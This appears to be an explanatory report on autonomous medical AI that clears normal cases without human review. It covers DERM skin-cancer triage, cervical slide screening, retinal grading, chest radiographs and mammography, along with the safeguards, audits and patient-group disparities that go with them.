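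At the earlier weight of 2,000 reads per missed cancer, the second read would easily be worthwhile. But most of the seven cancers in the NIHR ARC KSS evaluation were low-risk basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and very rarely spread. So were three of the four in North West England (the fourth was a squamous cell carcinoma). Whether to keep the second read therefore depends largely on how much harm is done by finding a basal cell carcinoma some months late. The economic model in the KSS evaluation showed slightly better health and lower costs without the second read, but it had little data on the harm from missed cancers.

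### Comparing DERM with dermatologists

The most quoted figure in DERM's favour is its negative predictive value for melanoma. Edge Health's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*, a white paper written for NHS England in 2024, gives 99.8%. It draws on 33,693 lesions, including 835 melanomas. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that the figure for dermatologists seeing patients face to face was 98.9%. These values would mean two melanomas per 1,000 cleared lesions for DERM and 11 for dermatologists.

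The table shows how much the negative predictive value of a hypothetical test changes with prevalence when its sensitivity is fixed at 95% and its specificity at 70%.

| Share of lesions with the disease | Negative predictive value of the test | The same if lesions were cleared at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 2.5% | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| 10% | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| 40% | 95.5% | 60.0% |

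DERM's own results vary in the same way. McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues report a value of 99.5% for all skin cancers in *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, based on 90,236 lesions assessed between December 2023 and November 2025, about 11% of which were cancers. Earnshaw and colleagues found only 85% because they calculated it among lesions that dermatologists had decided to biopsy, roughly 40% of which were cancers. DERM's sensitivity in that group was 95.3%, well within its usual range.

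Edge Health adjusted for this by comparing DERM and dermatologists at a similar rate of melanoma, but that doesn't make the lesions equally difficult. McLauchlan and colleagues, who all work for Skin Analytics, found that DERM recognised as benign 87.1% of the benign lesions that dermatologists had diagnosed by eye, but only 23.7% of those that had needed a biopsy. If 2.5% of lesions are melanomas and sensitivity is 95%, the first specificity gives 1.5 missed melanomas per 1,000 cleared lesions and the second gives 5.4. Dermatologists tested on many doubtful lesions will therefore look worse than DERM tested on ordinary referrals, even after matching for prevalence. DERM also isn't used on some of the body sites that are hardest to assess.

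The dermatologists' negative predictive value of 98.9% also looks suspiciously low because, at DERM's melanoma rate and a specificity of about 77%, it would mean they missed about a third of melanomas. Part of the explanation may be how studies count misses. In North West England, the dermatologists' leading diagnosis had a sensitivity of 88.5%, but they had sent every one of those lesions for biopsy or removal. A melanoma can therefore count as missed when the dermatologist thought it was probably benign but still ordered a biopsy.

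Studies that put the same lesions before DERM and dermatologists avoid most of these problems. NICE considered two:

| Study and reader | Sensitivity for cancer | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| DERM-005: DERM | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| DERM-005: dermatologists viewing images | 97.0% | 71.9% |
| DERM-003: DERM | 96.0% | 45.0% |
| DERM-003: dermatologists seeing patients | 93.8% | 77.4% |

Chance could easily explain the differences in sensitivity, but not the gap in specificity in DERM-003. That gap means dermatologists who see patients in person can reassure many more of them than DERM can. Marsden and Kemos (2024) conclude from DERM-005 that DERM identified significantly more lesions that needed no biopsy or urgent referral than teledermatologists did, but NICE's committee expected similar discharge rates based on the specificities. On this evidence, DERM is about as good as a dermatologist looking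 at photographs, and the large advantage in the white paper probably comes from comparing different patients.

### NICE's conditional recommendation

On 1 May 2025, NICE recommended DERM for use in NHS teledermatology services for three years while the company collects more evidence (guidance HTE24, now HTG746). In these services, dermatologists assess images sent by a clinic. NICE checks each year that the company is collecting the evidence and can withdraw the guidance if it isn't. After the three years, NICE will decide whether the NHS can adopt DERM routinely.

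The committee had originally wanted more research first. After several parties challenged the process, a resolution panel found that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments, under which committees weigh likely benefits against risks that a service can manage. The panel concluded that following the framework would have led to a conditional recommendation, so NICE changed the guidance, although the evidence had not become stronger.

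The committee saw no sign that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do, but neither head-to-head study had tested whether the two were equivalent. It was more doubtful about DERM's benefit, because a good teledermatology service already keeps many patients out of face-to-face clinics. Comparing DERM with face-to-face care alone therefore overstates its benefit. Estimates of teledermatology's specificity ranged from 35% to 84.3%, so the cost-effectiveness of adding DERM is very uncertain. NIHR ARC KSS estimated a return of £1.70 for every pound spent on DERM in hospitals and £2.50 for teledermatology without it, but warned that its data on teledermatology without DERM came mainly from the best services.

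NICE therefore wants most of the new evidence to compare teledermatology with and without DERM. It asks for:

- the numbers of referrals, face-to-face appointments and biopsies
- the number of lesions identified as benign, and how many of these patients move to a non-urgent dermatology queue
- the share of lesions that each service can assess, which the company's model puts at 81% with DERM and 90% without
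- accuracy for cancers and benign lesions, especially in people with black or brown skin.

### From second read to autonomous use

NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends that a new site consider starting with a second read and move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". Patients must give informed consent before DERM analyses their images. People with black or brown skin keep the second read for all three years, for reasons covered in "Differences between patient groups in who is cleared and who is missed".

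NHS England gives no number of cases or maximum miss rate that would justify the change. Thomas and colleagues had proposed at least six months of results at or above the target sensitivity, from at least two sites. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* interprets local confidence as confidence that staff take good photographs and apply the exclusion criteria correctly. This is sensible, since a single site can check both within weeks, but it could not measure the miss rate in that time. With 300 planned discharges and a true miss rate of 4 per 1,000, a site would expect about one cancer.

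The company estimates that a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals a year would save about £60,000 and 900 dermatologist appointments by dropping the second read. That £60,000 would pay for around 3,500 second reads at £17 each. If those reads caught cancers at the average rate in the table above, they would find about 14 of the roughly 600 cancers in a year's referrals. NICE's assessment group gave a similar estimate. It suggested that a second read might raise sensitivity from 95% to around 98%, which would mean finding at most 18 more of the 600 cancers.

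Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London began autonomous use of the AI in December 2024, after two years of working with Skin Analytics, as Zaman, Fearfield and Thomas report in *Steps Towards Safely Deploying the World's First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust later extended it to its other main hospital, as it announced in *West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology*. A rollout covering all 18 trusts in NHS England's South East region for three years began in autumn 2026. Skin Analytics expects the region to discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first appointment, according to a press release by Stanciuc, which also gives a figure of up to 40%.

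Without the second read, services also lose their main source of evidence about DERM's errors. McLauchlan and colleagues included only lesions that had a second read, because the others would have no reliable outcome. DERM's measured sensitivity could rise simply because nobody finds its misses, unless services audit a random sample of discharged patients or match discharged patients to cancer registries.

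### Objections and replies

DERM, like teledermatology without AI, assesses only the lesions that someone photographs. A dermatologist who sees the patient in person can examine the rest of her skin and may find a melanoma that the patient and her GP hadn't noticed. The clinical experts who advised NICE agreed that this is a benefit of face-to-face care, but said that services currently lack the capacity for full-body examinations. This argument is fair for current services, but it would be weaker if the time DERM saves made full examinations possible again.

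A "benign" label is also not a full diagnosis. DERM recognises only a few types of benign lesion, and some patients on the urgent pathway have inflammatory conditions that need treatment. A dermatologist might diagnose and treat these patients at the first appointment, whereas discharge may just move them to a slower queue. NICE's experts doubted that DERM would free much capacity if this happened often.

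Follow-up of discharged patients is incomplete. Neither Thomas and colleagues nor NIHR ARC KSS found anyone who returned with cancer after a discharge during the periods they studied (six months for NIHR ARC KSS). This is mildly reassuring about melanomas, which can change quickly, but is little evidence about basal cell carcinomas. Patients who have just been reassured may also wait longer before returning, or go to a different hospital. A dermatologist also reviewed every discharge in these evaluations, so the lack of patients returning with cancer is evidence about DERM and a dermatologist together.

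Skin Analytics replies in NICE's *Consultation comments and responses* that the current system also harms people. The company points out that one in three melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas are on non-urgent pathways, where 441,000 patients are waiting. If discharging harmless lesions let dermatologists see those patients sooner, the benefit could outweigh the harm from a few missed basal cell carcinomas. This is the best argument for autonomous discharge, but it holds only if the time saved shortens the queues.

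The evidence so far on whether AI triage shortens waits is discouraging. *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* (Carson, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) analysed public data from 24 NHS trusts before and after they introduced AI triage, and found no consistent change in the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis. Some trusts improved and others got worse. Many of them probably still used a second read, so autonomous discharge might do better. NHS Cheshire and Merseyside's *Supporting faster diagnosis in dermatology through AI* reports that 86% of urgent patients there met the 28-day standard in February 2026, and credits DERM with a supporting role. But that is one region's best month, and the AI's effect can't be separated from that of everything else that changed. A headline in Skin Analytics' *NHS England South East roll out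 AI skin cancer checks* (2026) credits the AI with freeing "62% more dermatologist capacity" in a Chelsea and Westminster evaluation. Freeing capacity doesn't necessarily shorten waits, since a service can use the extra appointments for other patients or lose them to rising demand.

Patients' views are mixed as well. In the NIHR ARC KSS survey, 85% rated the service good or very good, but 13% were uncomfortable with AI helping to diagnose them. Those patients had a second read, which both they and the staff found reassuring. The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 2,300 patients, GPs and members of the public chose between hypothetical AI tools for general practice. Every group cared most about avoiding missed cancers, and people preferred tools that still let them speak to a clinician.

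## Other programmes and products that clear cases without a human reader

DERM is a recent example of a practice that began with cervical smears. American laboratories were using a machine to clear slides by the early 2000s, and Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme has used software to clear retinal photographs since 2012. Both systems predate the deep learning methods used in today's products.

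### Cervical slides in the United States

In a cervical smear test, laboratory staff look through a microscope for cancerous or precancerous cells on a glass slide. AutoPap, made by the American company NeoPath, scanned slides with a video microscope and ranked them by how likely they were to contain abnormal cells. *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, a copy of the approval record, shows that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AutoPap for initial screening on 5 May 1998. AutoPap could exempt up to 25% of slides from human review. Staff read the rest, and read at least 15% of all slides a second time.

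AutoPap was not intended for slides that a laboratory considered high-risk. Oncology NEWS International's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* gives the examples of slides from women with HIV, an earlier abnormal result or bleeding after menopause. It also describes a study of 25,000 smears in which the system helped catch 33% more abnormalities than standard practice. That gain must have come from the ranking and the second readings, not from clearance.

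The product later became FocalPoint, and in 2001 the FDA extended its approval to a newer type of slide, according to *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*. Titus (2006), in *How Pap test automation is playing out*, found that two large users, Kaiser's regional laboratory in California and Massachusetts General Hospital, each cleared about a fifth of their slides without a human looking at them.

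Excluding high-risk slides was controversial. Some users told Titus that it denied the better method to the women who most needed it. One laboratory ran these slides through the machine for the ranking but still had staff read them all. That seems a sensible compromise, because it keeps the ranking without clearing anyone in whom a miss is especially likely. At another laboratory, excluding high-risk slides reduced the share of slides cleared from 23–24% to about 18%.

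### The English trial and its safeguards

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) tested FocalPoint and a rival system in Greater Manchester. In one arm, staff also read every slide by hand, which showed what clearance would have missed. FocalPoint marked 22% of slides as needing no further review. These slides included 3.1% of the detected cases of CIN2+, meaning moderate or severe precancerous changes or cancer. Clearing 22% of slides at random would have missed about 22% of the cases. At the trial's average rate of disease, this is about 2 missed cases per 1,000 slides cleared by FocalPoint.

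The trial also tested automation-assisted reading, in which the machine shows staff the parts of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells. Assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading, mostly because staff failed to recognise abnormalities the machine had shown them. Kitchener and colleagues therefore advised against it but judged clearance very reliable. They calculated that reading the cleared slides by hand would be worthwhile only for a health service willing to pay £2,500 for each additional case of CIN2+ detected.

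The National Health Service (NHS) then allowed English laboratories to use FocalPoint to clear slides without a human reader, under rules set out in *Implementation of 'No Further Review' (NFR) using the BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler* (Denton, Nuttall and colleagues, 2013). The manufacturer calibrated the machine on 1,000 consecutive slides from each laboratory and repeated this at least monthly. A change in staining or in the population screened required a new calibration. Laboratories could not submit slides from women outside the screening ages of 25 to 64.

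Two alarms tracked the share of slides cleared:

- If the share fell by at least 5 percentage points in three consecutive batches of 120 or more slides, the laboratory had to ask for an investigation. With a normal share of 23%, a fall that large would occur by chance in roughly one batch in ten, but in three consecutive batches only about once in a thousand times.
- If more than 25% of a batch scored below the threshold, the machine cleared only the lowest-scoring 25% and sent the excess to staff. If the excess came to more than 5% of the last 1,000 slides, the machine recalibrated, but it did not adopt the new threshold automatically.

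Laboratories could not use FocalPoint's results to report slides as negative while an alarm remained unresolved. Even in normal operation, someone had to look briefly at every slide it cleared, so in England FocalPoint replaced only the first full reading.

Public Health England's *Cervical screening* (2013) now carries a notice withdrawing the guidance because the programme no longer uses the equipment. This is probably because England now tests samples for human papillomavirus first, which leaves far fewer slides to read. Newer technology is not always more autonomous. For example, the FDA describes the AI in Hologic's Genius system for cervical slides as a tool to assist human review.

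### Retinal photographs in Scotland

Scotland's software first checks that a photograph of each retina is clear enough to assess. It then looks for microaneurysms and dot haemorrhages, the tiny bulges and bleeds that are usually the first visible signs of diabetic retinopathy. If it finds none in either eye, it clears the patient. Human graders assess everyone else.

Before the national launch, *Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy* (Fleming, Goatman and colleagues, 2010) tested the software on 33,535 consecutive patients from Glasgow and Fife whom staff had already graded. The software would have cleared 12,185 of them, or 36.3%. The original graders had asked for a referral, an early recall or another examination for 127 of these patients, so seven senior ophthalmologists graded their photographs again. They agreed with the software in 63 cases, disagreed in 37 and reached no consensus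 in 27. All seven gave the same grade in only 20 cases.

Fleming and colleagues report an error rate of 0.11% (37 of all 33,535 patients). Among cleared patients, the rate is 0.30%, or 0.53% if the software was wrong in all 27 undecided cases. The audit did not cover disease that both the software and the original graders missed.

The software missed none of the 697 patients whose retinopathy was more than mild. Of its 37 errors, 31 involved referable maculopathy, damage near the centre of the retina that a specialist needs to see. In another Scottish study, only 13.2% of patients with signs of this condition received laser treatment. At that rate, about four of the 31 would have needed it.

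The software also cleared 1,286 patients with mild retinopathy. The programme did not count these as errors because it would have invited the patients back after 12 months anyway. Defining a correct clearance by the patient's next step in care avoids many of the disputes that arise in chest radiography over what counts as "normal".

In an earlier study in the Grampian region, automated grading cleared 45.7% of patients. Fleming and colleagues suspect that artefacts explain the lower share in their audit. Dirt or faulty sensors in a camera can leave dots that look like microaneurysms, and eight of the ten cameras had such problems. These faults waste graders' time but are fairly safe, because they send healthy people to a human grader.

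WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom* reports that the national eye screening programme now clears about 40% of patients and invites them back after one or two years. The next screening may catch a missed case, but a two-year interval means a longer wait. *Artificial Intelligence and Corneal Confocal Microscopy* describes Scotland as the only part of the United Kingdom to use automated grading in its eye screening service.

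A deep learning successor could clear more patients. In *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme*, Fleming, Mellor and colleagues tested one on images from 179,944 people. It would clear 56% of screening episodes and detect 98.5% of referable disease. It missed 348 episodes of referable disease, or about 0.65 per 1,000 episodes cleared.

### ChestLink for chest radiographs

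ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, is allowed to report chest radiographs on its own only when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. Radiologists report all the others. The software is certified in Europe as a Class IIb device, which means medium to high risk. When Oxipit announced the certificate in 2022, it said the software would first analyse a hospital's past radiographs, then work under supervision with people checking its reports, and only then report alone.

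AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes an audit in Birmingham that compared ChestLink's results with 82,761 reports by clinicians. The software reported 9,821 radiographs as normal, about 12% of the total. Clinicians had recorded an abnormality in 426 cases that the software reported as normal, and 15 of these were clinically significant. It is unclear whether the 9,821 include the 426, but either way about 0.15% of cleared radiographs were significant misses. With only 15 misses, the true rate could plausibly be as high as the 0.25% in the year-long silent trial at five NHS sites. The audit only compared results with existing reports, so it is not evidence that the hospital let ChestLink report alone.

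Sectra, a Swedish medical imaging company, agreed in March 2026 to buy Oxipit (Sectra, 2026) and has since completed the purchase (AuntMinnie, *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*). The purchase may make ChestLink easier to adopt, since Sectra already sold it through its software marketplace. Sectra's announcement says customers in several markets use Oxipit's products, but it does not name a hospital where ChestLink reports without a radiologist.

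### Vara's certificate for mammograms

In September 2026, Vara received the first European certificate for an AI that reports screening mammograms without a radiologist. It covers examinations that the AI classifies as clearly normal. It applies only to organised screening, not to women with symptoms or to diagnostic work (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*).

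At least one radiologist must read every examination that the AI does not clear. The certificate therefore also allows a programme to move from two readers to one for these deferred cases, which would be a larger change than clearance alone.

The evidence for clearance is less direct than one might expect from the certificate. MedTech Dive and Constantin point out that PRAIM, Vara's largest study, tested AI-supported double reading, not clearance. Vara had already relied on PRAIM for an earlier certificate, which allows its AI to be an independent second reader. For the new certificate, the company emphasises its monitoring system, ATMON, and seven years of tracking every case in clinical use.

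ATMON sets a threshold for each site and tracks changes in mammography machines, the health of the software, daily performance, and cancer detection and recall rates. If these measures move outside set limits, it switches the site back to having radiologists read every examination. Vara presents ATMON as its way of meeting the European Union AI Act's requirement for human oversight. On this interpretation, humans oversee the system as a whole and need not look at each examination, the possibility Hovda and colleagues raised.

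Vara's announcement gives no figures for the limits, which matters because some of the signals are weak. Suppose a site screens 20,000 women a year, finds about 130 cancers, and has the AI clear 60% of examinations. If the miss rate among cleared cases tripled from 0.2 to 0.6 per 1,000, the site would miss about five more cancers a year. The number of cancers found each year can vary by around 20 in either direction by chance, so the cancer detection rate would not reveal the problem. A change of machine or a sudden shift in the share of women cleared would be much easier to notice.

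### Permission and actual use

| System | Permission | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPap, later FocalPoint, in the United States | FDA approval in 1998 | Two large laboratories cleared about a fifth of slides in 2006 |
| FocalPoint in England | NHS guidance | Staff looked briefly at every cleared slide, and the programme no longer uses the machine |
| Scottish retinal grading | Adopted by the national programme | Nationwide since 2012 |
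| DERM | Conditional NICE recommendation in 2025 | Autonomous discharge at some NHS hospitals |
| ChestLink | European certificate | Sectra's announcement names no hospital where it reports alone |
| Vara | European certificate in 2026 | Vara's announcement names no programme that has switched it on |

A European certificate allows a company to sell a product for a stated use, but does not oblige screening programmes to adopt the product. Vara does not expect immediate adoption and acknowledges that some screening guidelines do not yet permit autonomous triage. The European Commission advises only conditionally against relying on a single AI-supported reader. The United Kingdom has a binding rule that a human must sign each report, which prevents ChestLink from reporting alone there and presumably applies to mammograms too.

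### How the safeguards compare

Exclusion criteria serve two purposes. Scotland sends unclear photographs to graders because the software can't judge them. AutoPap's rule on high-risk slides and Vara's rule on women with symptoms exclude groups in which disease is more common. Kitchener and colleagues had found FocalPoint's clearance more reliable when they restricted it to routine screening slides, but the NHS in England also allowed it for women with earlier abnormal results.

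FocalPoint and ATMON both have automatic alarms and a route back to full human reading. This route works only if a programme still has enough readers. If an AI clears 60% of mammograms and the programme has cut its staff to match, returning to full reading would suddenly give the remaining radiologists two and a half times as many examinations. FocalPoint could clear at most 25% of slides, so laboratories would have had at most a third more to read in full. A programme that clears a larger share needs either reserve staff or permission to delay results.

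The systems differ most in how far humans check the cleared cases. England required a brief look at every cleared slide, and many DERM sites have kept a second read. In the United States, AutoPap's second readings covered slides that staff had already read, not those the machine had cleared. A common compromise is to audit a small random sample of cleared cases, but this works poorly when misses are rare.

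Suppose an AI clears 20,000 cases and humans audit 5% of them, or 1,000. If the miss rate is 0.1 per 1,000, the AI misses two cases, and the audit sample contains 0.1 of them on average. The table assumes the auditors recognise every miss.

| Miss rate per 1,000 cleared | Expected misses in the audit | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 1 | 1 | 63% |
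| 3 | 3 | 95% |

An audit could therefore find no missed cases even if the miss rate were thirty times the intended one. Audits could still reveal a complete breakdown. If a mammography AI started clearing women at random, the 1,000 audited examinations would contain about six cancers, and radiologists would probably find four of them.

Ruling out a miss rate of 0.1 per 1,000 takes 30,000 checked cases, which means 600,000 cleared cases at an audit rate of 5%. A single hospital would need decades to clear that many. Vara's software processes more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany, so a pooled audit there could reach the total in four or five months if the AI cleared the share it tagged as normal in PRAIM. Pooling would help detect a fault in the software, but a problem with one clinic's mammography machine could go unnoticed in the national average, so each site would still need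 its own alarms for changes in the scores.

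## Differences between patient groups in who is cleared and who is missed

A national average can hide poor results for one group of patients. To find such a group, a service needs three figures for each group: the share of cases the AI clears, the miss rate among cleared cases, and the AI's sensitivity. The table gives these figures for two invented groups with the same threshold.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
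|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Cases with cancer | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| Cleared | 7,000 (70%) | 400 (40%) | 7,400 (67%) |
| Cancers cleared | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Miss rate per 1,000 cleared | 0.14 | 2.5 | 0.27 |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 75% | 97% |

The AI looks excellent overall because nearly all the cancers are in group A. In group B it clears a smaller share of people, and those it clears are more than 17 times as likely to have cancer as those it clears in group A. But group B has only four cancers, so the 95% confidence interval for the AI's sensitivity there runs from about 19% to 99%. If the AI missed two of the 64 cancers at random, at least one would be in group B about 12% of the time. These figures justify collecting more data on group B, but they don't show that the AI works worse there.

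A formula connects the three measures:

miss rate among cleared cases = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) / share cleared

For group B, this is 0.004 × 0.25 / 0.4, or 2.5 per 1,000. If disease is more common in one group than the other, the two groups can't match on all three measures unless the AI misses nothing, so anyone who wants equal treatment has to choose which measure to equalise.

One threshold can produce different results across patient groups for several reasons. As described earlier, the miss rate rises with prevalence even if sensitivity stays the same. If a group's scores are all somewhat higher, perhaps because of its mammography machine, the AI clears fewer people and also misses fewer cancers. Poor images can make healthy and diseased cases harder to tell apart, so the AI clears fewer people and still misses more cancers. Group B fits this last pattern, so a new threshold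 could improve its sensitivity only by clearing even fewer people.

### Why deferral can widen a gap

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that letting an AI defer its doubtful cases to a human often helps least in the groups on which the AI is unreliable. They tested models on five datasets of photographs, text and chest radiographs, and measured accuracy on the cases each model kept. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more often. In one text dataset, abstaining on half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. In a dataset of faces, accuracy in the worst group fell.

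Jones and colleagues explain this using the margin, which is the model's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of its confidence when its answer is wrong. Deferral removes the cases with margins near zero. The remaining cases all have confident answers, some right and some wrong, so a group with many confident wrong answers gains little from deferral. The table shows three invented groups whose margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model defers every case where its confidence is below 1.

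| Average margin in the group | Accuracy without deferral | Accuracy on the cases kept | Share of cases kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

The gap between the first two groups grows from 24 to 27 percentage points, and the third group is worse off than without deferral.

The chest radiograph example is the most worrying for autonomous clearance. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses fluid in patients without a tube, many of whom have not yet been diagnosed. If the AI has high confidence that such a patient has no fluid, it will not defer the case to a human reader.

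The study covers only the cases the model keeps. A patient group whose cases are often deferred to human readers might still do well overall if those readers diagnose them accurately. Jones and colleagues left that question for later work.

More recent papers mostly agree with the warning. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) traces the problem to models being most uncertain about under-represented groups, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that abstention based on confidence affects small subgroups differently. But the second paper also cites a result by Schreuder and Chzhen that a classifier forced to decide every case can't always have equal error rates across groups. Deferral can therefore make a fair division possible, though a confidence threshold alone won't ensure one.

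In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) tried to build fairness into the deferral rule. Madras and colleagues had already added a penalty for unequal error rates to learning to defer, but according to Zhang and colleagues, the earlier system needs to know each new patient's group. PecMan, the new system, needs group labels only for training. It trains a separate predictor for each group, then uses the image alone to decide how much weight to give each predictor and the clinician. In tests on public datasets, it achieved better trade-offs between accuracy, equity and clinicians' workload than methods that address only fairness or only deferral.

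Deferral can reduce a difference between patient groups, as CoDoC's results by age show. In the British data, the AI alone had significantly lower specificity than the human reader for women over 70. Dvijotham and colleagues found that CoDoC deferred more of these women's cases, although it had no information about age. These deferrals recovered much of the lost specificity, but CoDoC still didn't outperform the reader in this group.

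CoDoC uses only the score, so it must have deferred more of the older women because more of them had scores in the range it defers. Dvijotham and colleagues describe this as CoDoC identifying groups in which the reader is better, but CoDoC can't correct an age difference that the scores don't reflect. They say their evidence that CoDoC reduces variation between groups is preliminary.

### Measured differences in breast screening

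The best data on clearance by breast density come from Norway. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024) scored 99,489 examinations with the version of Transpara later used in the AITIC trial. The table uses their counts to show what would happen if the AI cleared examinations with scores of 1 to 7, as it did in AITIC.

| Breast density | Share cleared | Screen-detected cancers cleared | Sensitivity for these cancers | Misses per 1,000 cleared |
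|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatty | 79% | 7 of 81 | 91% | 0.44 |
| Scattered dense tissue | 70% | 9 of 369 | 98% | 0.26 |
| Heterogeneously dense | 68% | 5 of 200 | 98% | 0.31 |
| Extremely dense | 66% | 0 of 38 | 100% | 0 |

The AI did worst in fatty breasts, which is unexpected because dense tissue hides tumours and makes mammograms harder to read. One possible reason is that the table includes only cancers the radiologists found, and in dense breasts these may be mostly the obvious ones.

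Interval cancers, by contrast, occurred after 4.1 per 1,000 examinations of extremely dense breasts and 0.4 per 1,000 examinations of fatty breasts. About a third of all interval cancers had scores of 1 to 7. If that share is the same at every density, about 2 in 1,000 cleared women with extremely dense breasts would have an interval cancer, compared with 0.2 in 1,000 with fatty breasts. The radiologists had missed these cancers too, so clearance would not add to them. But a "normal" result, whether from AI or a radiologist, is much less reassuring for a woman with extremely dense breasts.

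Findings from other studies differ on which breast density is riskiest. A review, *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, describes a simulation in which six of the seven cancers that the AI cleared were in dense breasts. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* reports that AI found 63.6% of cancers in heterogeneously dense breasts and radiologists found 75.8%, a borderline difference that could be due to chance. In extremely dense breasts, the AI did better than the radiologists on every measure. A screening programme would have to check how its own AI system performs at each density instead of assuming that it does worst in dense breasts.

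Kelly and colleagues found no systematic disparities by ethnicity among 115,973 British women, but many of their groups were small. Their test required the AI's sensitivity to be no more than 5 percentage points below the first human reader's, and the AI failed it in two groups. In the most deprived tenth of areas, it failed even though its sensitivity was 7 points higher than the reader's, because the confidence interval ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher. Among 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, its sensitivity was 4.8 points lower, a difference of one cancer if cancer was as common among them as in the whole study.

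Kelly and colleagues also found that the AI somewhat overestimated risk in Asian women and in women aged 50 to 59. Such an AI would clear fewer healthy women in these groups. It would also clear fewer healthy women imaged on the newer Hologic machines, because it flagged them far more often than women imaged on older ones. But all these results come from using the AI as a second reader, and groups with similar results at its recall threshold may differ at the much lower threshold needed for clearance.

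Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, compared cancer detection between patient groups in 306,839 British examinations. Double reading found 9.9 cancers per 1,000 White women and 8.0 per 1,000 others. With AI replacing many of the second reads, the figures were 9.6 and 7.9, so the existing difference persisted but did not widen. Oberije and colleagues, several of whom worked for the AI's developer, argue that equal results may be impossible because groups differ biologically. They propose that AI should leave no group systematically worse off than under current care. This is a sensible minimum, but it would also allow a disparity to continue when better care could reduce it.

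Some differences appear only in patients with a particular medical history. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers women with breast clips from earlier biopsies. By its counts, the AI gave an elevated score to 9.8% of cancer-free women not recorded as White, compared with 6.1% of cancer-free White women. With higher scores, women not recorded as White would be cleared less often but would not be at greater risk of a missed cancer.

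### Missed findings on chest radiographs

Missed disease is the more serious concern with chest radiographs. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that AI models were more likely to classify an abnormal radiograph as normal if the patient was female, young, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes. No human reader would correct these errors if the AI cleared the radiographs on its own.

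In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) examined whether such models are worse at ranking some groups' images or just give some groups higher scores. They tested 117 models at two American hospitals. Within each hospital, no model had a significant racial difference in AUC. But at a shared threshold, the false-positive rate differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed findings.

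The results for patients under 40 at one hospital show how this would affect clearance. In the last column, everyone below the threshold counts as cleared, and 5% of each group is assumed to have the finding.

| Group | Findings detected | False alarms | Misses per 1,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 50% | 13% | 29 |
| White | 70% | 28% | 21 |

The Hispanic patients would be cleared quickly more often and would also have more missed findings. These miss rates are far higher than a real service would accept, because the models' thresholds were set for a target sensitivity of only 80%. A more cautious threshold would reduce the misses but could still leave a gap between patient groups.

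The study does not prove that the models rank every group equally well, because at one of the hospitals a typical test could have missed an AUC difference of up to about 0.08. Even with equal AUCs, clearance could miss more disease in one group than in another, because it depends on the few diseased cases with very low scores.

Unlike with race, the AUC also varied significantly between age groups, in 64 of the 117 models. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a similar problem in three collections of radiographs. In each collection, sensitivity was lower for patients under 40, at 77% to 81%, than for the two older age groups. Specificity for patients under 40 was 21% to 29%, compared with 70% to 73% for those aged 40 to 64. This resembles group B, where the AI clears fewer people and misses more disease.

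### The second read for black and brown skin

NHS England recommends that patients with black or brown skin continue to get a second read from a human throughout DERM's three-year evidence period, even at sites where the AI discharges other patients on its own. DERM's performance in patients with black or brown skin looks similar to its performance in others, but the data include few of these patients and even fewer cancers among them.

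NICE heard that fewer than 0.5% of British skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. In DERM's two head-to-head studies, 0% and 1% of patients had black skin. Newer data from DERM's company include no missed cancers in patients with the two darkest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, but NICE considered the numbers too small to be sure. The evidence on dermatology models in general is equally uncertain. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant difference by skin type, but they had only 689 test images of the two darkest types.

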